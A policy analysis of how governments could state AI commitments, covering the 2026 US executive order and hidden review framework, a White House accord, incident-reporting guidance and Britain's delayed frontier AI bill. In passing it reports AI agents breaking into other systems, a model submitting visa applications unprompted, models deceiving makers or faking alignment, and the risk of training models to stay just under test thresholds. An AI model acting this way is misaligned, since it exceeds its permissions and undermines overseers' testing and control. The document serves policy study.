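Unlike a company's commitment, a government's would describe what the state will do. For example, a government might promise that if its testing institute cannot rule out that a model can break into a defended network without expert help, it will restrict the model to vetted customers for 90 days while the institute investigates. If the institute finds nothing more by then, the restriction lapses. Developers could plan for both the restriction and its end, and foreign governments could see that the restriction was routine and did not signal an emergency.

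The measurement problem affects this promise less than it affected Anthropic's, because the promise applies while nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Weak evidence would trigger only a modest, temporary duty, and a ban or a long delay would require stronger evidence. The drawback is false alarms. If quick tests can no longer clear any leading model, every new release would face the 90 days, which would amount to a waiting period for the whole industry. The institute would need tests that can still clear some strong models, and it would have to replace them often. It would also have to publish how it scores cheating and how confident it must be. Publishing this makes it easier for a developer to train a model to stay just under the threshold, a risk the US order of 2026 avoided by keeping its cyber benchmark classified. A government could publish the ability being tested, the scoring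 rule and the consequence, and keep only the test questions secret.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that legislators leave thresholds and evaluation metrics to expert authorities. This would be the easiest way to keep replacing tests frequently, and the authorities could also move a threshold when a model reached it.

Governments would certainly feel pressure to move the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples of promises people might have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI appeared to deceive its makers or to fake agreement with their aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development continued. The post concludes that companies should honour the promises they would have made. But nobody made those promises, and people in 2020 could not know how dangerous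 the behaviour would be in practice, so the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic may likewise have changed its autonomy tests because it had learned more about the danger. However, a company that weakened its tests under commercial pressure would give the same explanation, and outsiders can rarely check it without confidential evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about safety claims generally.

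A government has a large advantage over a company because it can apply the same rule to every developer in its market. This removes much of the fear that a cautious company will lose to a careless one. But the government can't apply the rule to developers abroad, and a minister whose threshold is about to halt a national champion will hear many warnings about foreign competition. Officials would then face some of the pressure that Karnofsky felt to find that the model had not quite crossed the threshold.

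Two rules would make that harder. The government could have a body that is not responsible for the industry's growth decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it could apply any new threshold only to models tested after the change. A minister who thought the old threshold too cautious could still raise it, but a model that had already crossed it would have to face the promised restriction first.

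## The 2026 US order and the framework that was not published

In 2026 the Trump administration built something close to a government if-then commitment. It planned a test for dangerous hacking ability and a limited period of government access to models that reached a threshold. It gave the main role in decisions to an intelligence agency that has no duty to promote the AI industry. But it published very little of this. While officials were still designing the system, the government used other means to take one company's models off the market and slow another company's release.

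### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a breakthrough in hacking ability. This was awkward for President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order and promised not to interfere with developers. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* describes months of debate inside the administration about what to do.

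One draft order would have asked developers to submit their most capable models to the government up to 90 days before public release. In May Trump declined to sign it because he thought it too close to regulation, and Politico published a leaked text on 22 May. On 2 June, eleven days after the leak, he signed Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to the leaked one. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the most significant change shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow their releases.

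### What Section 3 says

Most of the order is about defending computer networks, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it that way. Agencies must protect their own systems, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3, on frontier models, serves the same purpose, because a model that finds flaws helps defenders most if they can use it before attackers can.

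The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The work is shared by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks). They must test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins, a law firm, points out that the order doesn't define this term. But the tests are about hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

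The order is less clear about who designates a model. It tells officials to determine the threshold, then says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the director also decides whether a particular model is covered. The part of Section 3 about individual models refers only to "the Federal Government". A company that disputed a designation would want to know whether it had to persuade one official or several agencies. On either reading, the head of an intelligence agency has the main authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, only has to be consulted.

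Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive it early. In return, the developer gets protection for its trade secrets, and officials may share their test results with it "as appropriate". The developer doesn't get a clearance or a promise that the government will take no further action on the model, and under Section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

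The order offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to the trusted partners, and sets no limit on how long those partners may have it before the public does. EDUCAUSE and De Mooy, however, both describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. If the partners then use it for 30 days before public release, the public gets it on 1 October, 60 days after the government did. The cut from 90 days may therefore be smaller than it looks.

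Section 3 ends with the provision that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or approval before release. This promise not to turn the framework into a licence is narrow, because it covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The promise therefore did not rule out using another law to stop a release, which the government did ten days later.

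### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, probably because it could not check the nationality of every user. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which puts its end at about 1 July. She writes that Anthropic's customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to a critical supplier, and that they had no published criteria for predicting when it would return.

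The order's legal basis was not obvious. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even when that person is in the United States. But a chatbot's user sees only its answers, which don't exist until the user asks for them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a foreign user therefore has only "potential access" to anything sensitive, and that the Commerce Department's export bureau has said potential access doesn't count as a release. The government could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but the list has no category for model weights, because in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one. A careful lawyer who read the rules the day before the 12 June order would probably not have predicted it.

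On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. If De Mooy's count is right, Anthropic's models were still unavailable that day, so OpenAI knew what could happen to a developer whose model worried the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean much less.

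On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The company had waited twelve days. The order's 30-day limit does not cover this wait, because it applies before partners get a model, and OpenAI's partners already had this one. Section 3 contains no step at which the government approves a public launch. Officials had also not finished the framework, so both cases show what the government was prepared to do without it rather than how the framework works.

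### A finished framework that outsiders can't read

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unknown: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary. Days later an official said the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had met its deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

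In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it had not been. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether taking part prevents a company from sharing its model with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, for example, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release. No published version had appeared by early December.

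Applied to the order, the five questions from the start give these answers:

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of "covered frontier models" that choose to take part | Which models have that status |
| What triggers action? | Hacking ability above a threshold | The threshold, the tests and how sure officials must be |
| What duty follows? | None in law; participants give access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Whether officials can ask for longer, and what happens if a company refuses or a model looks dangerous |
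| Who decides? | Mainly the director of the NSA, after consulting others | The standard for decisions, the reasons and any appeal |
| How can it change? | The president can revoke the order at any time | How officials revise the threshold or the framework, and whether they warn developers |

The developer in the opening example, whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws, can tell from this that the order might concern it, but not whether its model is covered or what it risks if it doesn't ask.

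Some groups know more than others about what is in the right-hand column. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The system may be fairly predictable for a large company that has read the framework, but start-ups and foreign governments have to guess or find someone who has read it.

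### Is it a licence?

Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning that companies participate voluntarily under the law but in practice wait for the government's approval before releasing a model. The fullest version of this argument is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licence, but argues that the sequence of steps did so in practice. The government forced one company to withdraw its models, then asked another to delay a launch, and the second company agreed. He regards the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model.

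The sequence is good evidence about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its plans at the government's request, and nobody seems to dispute that it waited for approval before the full launch. It is weaker evidence of a continuing system, because there were only two cases, both in the same month and before the framework was complete. A clearer test would be a developer that declined to take part and released a powerful model anyway. If the government took no action against it, the arrangement would look voluntary. No such case is publicly known, which could mean that companies are afraid to refuse or that they are content to cooperate.

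Conner also argues that officials could abuse the system without anyone noticing. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk", so the export controls could have been a response to the models' hacking ability, or partly a punishment. Conner accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without a published standard, outsiders have nothing to compare Anthropic's treatment against. This is the strongest reason for publishing one, and it holds even if the controls were not a punishment.

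The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the same worry from the other side of politics. It warned that even a well-meant regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool for a later administration. It preferred to have companies share models with the Commerce Department's existing testing centre a few weeks before release. That centre had at least published some of its assessments, but De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop.

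De Mooy's complaints are more practical. The government had published no criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had early access to models. Early access can be worth a lot to a bank or a security company, so she calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. The government has also published no way for developers to challenge a decision and no explanation of what happens when the 30 days end. She wants developers to be free to release models unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

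As the administration claims, the order creates no legal duty to submit a model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, finds that the order broadly continues an existing approach based on voluntary testing and cooperation with industry. A company that ignored Section 3 would break no law, but its lawyers would have to consider every other law that the government might use against it, and after 12 June that includes export controls. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, which seems about right.

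The administration's defenders can also argue that a test of hacking ability has to be secret. Publishing the tasks would make it easier for developers to train a model to stay just under the threshold, and would show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack the NSA fears most. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that export rules have for decades used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a threshold for hacking ability means little unless the test is also public. Even so, the government could describe the kind of ability it is worried about.

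The argument for secrecy applies to only part of what is missing. Knowing how long a review can last, whether a developer can appeal or how many models the government reviewed last year would not help anyone break into a computer. The order doesn't require secrecy on these points either. It calls for a "classified benchmarking process" but describes the framework only as "voluntary", so the government chose to keep the whole framework private.

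The defenders also point to speed, and the record partly supports them. Officials reacted to a new model within days, and OpenAI got its answer in under two weeks, faster than Congress could have passed a statute. But officials can also decide quickly under a published procedure. Haste also seems to have had a drawback in Anthropic's nineteen days, since a prepared procedure might have limited the measure to the users or abilities that worried the government.

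"Licensing" therefore accurately describes what happened to GPT-5.6, though not what the order says. The public can't tell whether the system since August is closer to the order's text or to the handling of GPT-5.6, because the documents that would show this are not public.

### How the position became so unclear

Part of the cause was disagreement inside the administration. Officials who wanted a review got the tests and the government access into the order, while officials who wanted no new burden on industry got the shorter period and the denial of any licensing power. Each group could then read the text in its own way. The order does not settle what happens when a company refuses a government that is seriously worried about its model, the question on which the two groups were most likely to disagree.

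The administration also lacked a law suited to its aim. An article in Just Security notes that the order invokes no specific statute, and argues that the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one. The White House left open what would happen to companies that refused. Announcing a penalty would have invited a lawsuit, while announcing that refusal had no consequences would have greatly reduced its influence.

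The government then classified the threshold, the part of the system that an outsider would most need to know. It also dealt with the cases one at a time. Anthropic faced an order and OpenAI a request, with different terms and lengths of delay. These decisions don't set a precedent, because the government has not published its reasons. The next developer can see what happened to each company but can't tell which facts about its own model would lead to the same treatment.

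### The September accord

In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and incidents involving other companies followed. By September people worried that models might hack on their own during testing, as well as that criminals might use them to hack. Section 3 does not directly address the risk of models hacking on their own. The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the accord.

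The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and then an independent auditor or evaluator does the same. A committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems get fixed.

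The accord covers more dangers than Section 3 and says more about what a company must do, but it still leaves most of the substance to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, and that the signatories will develop standards in regular meetings. Two companies could hire auditors who looked for different things, and both could truthfully report that they had passed.

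Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It may still gain some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law and was already investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company falsely told the public that it had the accord's controls in place, the FTC would have an obvious argument that the company had engaged in deception. A company could reduce that risk by promising less, as it could under California's SB 53.

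On the same day, Trump signed an order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term by 28 November. In American government documents the term now refers to AI in general, including systems already on sale, rather than to AI far more capable than people. A foreign official who reads about a "super intelligence incident" could easily misjudge how serious it was.

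### A duty to report, with voluntary guidance

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who would coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by February 2027. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, as Gold (2026) reported on 13 October in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, after another one in May. The model did not break into the department's systems, and the department processed none of the applications.

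The group told Axios that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. But the article describes no way to check whether companies comply and no penalty if they don't. The group also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but a company could not tell from this how serious an incident must be before it has to report, how quickly it must do so, or which law it would break by staying silent. As in June, officials had made a demand without stating a consequence, though companies now had an example of what the government might do.

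On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that was much more precise. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They include giving an agent access only to what its task requires, routing its internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and being able to cut it off quickly. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit any mistake in the controls. They also advise against starting or resuming a training run until company leaders are satisfied with a risk assessment.

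The guidance also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event that falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it counts as a near-miss. The visa applications would probably qualify, since the agencies give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, and the attack on Hugging Face almost certainly would. This is a considerable improvement on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

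The word "uninstructed" will cause some trouble, however. The agencies treat an agent as instructed even if the order came from an attacker, for example through a command hidden in a web page that the agent read. An agent that sends a company's money to a stranger has caused a control incident if it acted on its own, but not if it obeyed a hidden command. In the first hours, when a report would be most useful, the company may still be investigating which of these happened. A reporting duty built on this definition would therefore need to cover suspected incidents too.

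Within a week, the government announced an undefined reporting duty and separately published a definition that carried no obligation. If it had combined the two, developers would have known what they had to report, but not what would happen if they didn't.

### The dates set in December

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and agreed some dates, which appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

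| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is less clear what the auditor will do, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for them to audit against. An auditor could help to write those standards in January, but would then be judging the company partly by the auditor's own advice. The companies can also miss the dates, or change them by agreement with the White House, without breaking any law.

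The same statement repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That helps a bank decide whether to replace its encryption this month, but the bank still can't tell from it what kind of discovery would change the government's mind.

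## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

In 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the first state institute for testing advanced models. The Labour Party then promised a law on frontier AI. By early December 2026, after more than two years in office, Labour had published neither a draft nor a consultation on its contents.

### What ministers promised

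Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning, the government made a more cautious commitment in the King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out its plans for new laws. It would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the speech's background briefing contained no details of an AI bill. The government had not publicly defined "most powerful" or specified any duties for developers.

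The Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that officials wanted the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Officials reportedly also wanted it to turn the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

Under the commitments made in Seoul, each company set its own thresholds. The plans did not make clear whether the law would hold a developer to its existing policy, let it write a new one, or impose the same thresholds on everyone. Greater independence for the Institute would not by itself have let its testers demand access to a model.

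A witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in published evidence, that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT, and had heard rumours that the consultation had slipped into the new year. A law that covers only future models needs a start date or a threshold, because every future model eventually becomes a current one, but ministers published neither.

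### How the wording changed

In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, all but confirmed a Politico report that the bill was very unlikely to go ahead, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and later minister for AI, was less direct. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 about the bill's progress and timetable, Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February he wrote that Britain should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, which means leaving a medical tool, for example, to the medical regulator. That left room for a law on the few remaining systems, which were the ones the manifesto had addressed.

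The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) points instead to the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled "sandboxes".

OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In early August, Narayan told Reuters that if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time", and regulation seemed likely to help, "of course, we will look at it", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. His answer resembled an if-then commitment, but he did not say what event would lead to regulation or what the rule would be.

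On 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan gave Parliament a long account of the incidents. He warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI abilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them. He listed new spending, cybersecurity guidance and a bill on the cyber defences of essential services, but no frontier AI bill. By 12 October his language was stronger. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech covered in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

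On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, said he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the compact. Two would have developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risk. Britain could require both by statute without an international agreement, at least from companies that do business there. But two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated domestic law. The timing of any British bill therefore depends partly on what other governments, including those of the United States and China, agree to.

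### Official reasons and reported ones

Ministers have given several reasons for doing without the bill. One is the principle of regulating AI where people use it. Another is growth. When asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister pointed to the growth bill and the opportunities AI would bring (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan had also told Parliament that no country could deal with the risks alone. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British people the overriding priority. He said this meant examining how regulation needed to respond "as the technology develops" and "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he gave neither as a reason for delay.

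The White House explanation comes from press reports, not from these official reasons. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour figures, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration and to avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright.

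Copyright was a difficult subject to add to the bill. The two chambers of Parliament had already passed a data bill back and forth because they disagreed about AI and copyright, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. UK Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update* shows that ministers were still trying to "find a way forward" for both AI and the creative industries in December 2025. Adding copyright would therefore have delayed rules for a few companies' most dangerous models until that dispute was settled.

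The account about Washington rests on anonymous sources, but it is plausible because the leading American companies supply most of the models that the Institute tests. Disagreement within the government may also have played a part. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

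### What the AI Security Institute can do without a law

The Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. It gets early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Its testers produce evidence that the government would otherwise have to rely on the companies for. In May 2026, for example, the Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

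A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the Institute tested models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves, and had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months (Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*). But a developer whose model crosses one of these lines breaks no law. The Institute can warn the company and tell ministers. It cannot demand access to a model, require a safeguard or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

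Access has failed at least twice, for different reasons. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the 2023 summit. By August 2026, according to Narayan, Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that at some point before October the Trump administration prevented testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government had worked with the companies and Washington to "retain" access, and that the Institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.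 Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro both describe this as a resumption.

A power to compel would help with the first kind of failure, because Parliament could make access a condition of doing business in Britain. It would help much less with the second. If the United States ordered a company to withhold a model and Britain ordered it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the American order and stay out of the British market.

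The Institute was also one of the organisations whose AI agents went beyond their instructions in 2026. It stopped the tests, investigated and published the results, which was more than any law required. But a body that runs risky experiments would be in an awkward position if it also had to punish companies for theirs.

### A clause in the cyber bill

The government came closest to a new power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duties of essential services such as energy and health. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Ministers would set out the detail after consulting industry, in secondary legislation, which they write under powers in an Act (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

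People who read the amendment disagreed about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. On her reading, an energy company's use of a model could bring the model's developer under the law as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objected that the clause is too narrow, because it lets the government gather information only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. They may have been looking at different parts of the same text. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, pressed the minister to name one incident that the clause would cover, he replied that he might need to answer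 by letter. Developers probably can't tell which incidents are covered until the secondary legislation appears.

### Two committees ask for a statute

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. According to Mondaq, it wanted the bill to match the "scale and seriousness" of the threats that AI poses to human rights. The proposal is much wider than Labour's manifesto promise of rules for a handful of developers. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* shows that the inquiry covered the development and use of AI technologies in general.

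The government does not appear to have published a formal reply by early December, although by convention it answers such reports within two months. The closest thing to a reply is Narayan's letter of 23 September to a different committee, in which he made no commitments.

In a June debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative, said he would rather have existing regulators apply common principles, and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation, than have the committee's single regulator. This makes sense for a hiring program or a medical device, because existing regulators know those fields. It works less well for a frontier model before release, because the model has no particular use yet and so no obvious regulator.

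The business committee's proposal of 18 November addresses that gap better. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the Institute. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, a decision that California and the EU left mostly to the companies.

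Parliament has one bill on the subject, a ban on superintelligence that ControlAI drafted and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it. Bills from individual members rarely pass without government support.

### Was it sensible to wait?

A bill drafted in the autumn of 2024 could easily have become outdated. OpenAI had just announced its first reasoning model, and rules for frontier AI still usually applied based on the amount of computing used in training. The incidents of 2026 all arose in testing or development, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered them. Making the voluntary commitments binding would also have caused problems. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. A British law that let companies rewrite their policies would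 have allowed this, while one that froze the policies would have enforced a promise that Anthropic considered unworkable.

Smith adds that Britain depends on foreign models and cannot risk deterring their developers. She cites GovAI research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU, and she blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no AI statute, so the 7 per cent must come from other laws or from commercial choices. The difference between Britain and the EU, 4 releases in every 100, is a better rough guide to how many releases an EU-style law might delay or prevent, though some of that difference may have other causes.

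These arguments are much stronger against a detailed law than against a short one. Without predicting which technique would come next, Parliament could have given the Institute a right of access and required developers to report serious incidents. California enacted a reporting duty within a year of Newsom's veto, although it defined the incidents too narrowly.

The delay also left developers without a stable position. Existing British law was clear, since it contained no duties specifically for frontier models, but a company planning a training run for the following year had to consider what Parliament would do next. In the course of 2026, ministers said first that they would not speculate, then that they would look at regulation, and then that they would legislate wherever necessary. The public didn't know which danger would make the government act, either. Narayan said the summer's incidents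 showed that highly capable models were running without adequate controls. One would expect a government waiting for evidence to be looking for something like this, but ministers had never said what would count, so nobody could hold them to a standard.

If the government accepted the business committee's timetable, the new session would probably open around mid-2027. A contested bill often takes most of a year to pass, so the AI bill's duties would be unlikely to bind any developer before 2028, four years after the manifesto.

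## Why governments leave their positions unclear

British ministers never said what evidence would make them legislate, and the White House finished a framework but kept it private. Each government had its own reasons, but economists, lawyers and political scientists have also proposed general explanations for this kind of silence. Some of these explanations reflect better on governments than others.

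### Dangers that nobody can list

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. A government wondering whether a neighbour will invade faces uncertainty because, unlike an insurer covering house fires, it has no long record of similar cases to count.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI risks are harder to assess than those of drugs or climate change, because nobody can list all the possible disasters. A regulator worried that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and only has to learn from trials how often the drug causes it at a given dose. Climate scientists know what to measure, such as temperatures and sea levels. With AI, officials can name some possible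 disasters, such as a failed power grid or a new pathogen, but they have to assume that the list is incomplete.

This matters for any rule meant to match the expected harm. Carpenter and colleagues borrow a model from insurance in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. If disasters of type $k$ happen $\lambda_k$ times a year on average and cost $\xi_k$ each, the expected harm per year is

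$$H=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\xi_k.$$

Suppose a $10 billion cyberattack happens once in 20 years and a $200 billion pandemic once in 400. Each adds $500 million a year to expected losses, so a precaution that prevented both would be worth up to $1 billion a year. Leaving out a disaster that nobody has imagined makes this total too low, and officials can't tell whether it is too low by a tenth or by a factor of ten. History may not help, because people tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem.

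*Dark Speculation* proposes a remedy borrowed from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday. Insurers can do this even though no such attack has happened. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost, and the two would keep repeating the exercise. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to limit both panic and complacency, though they accept that the scenarios would miss some dangers.

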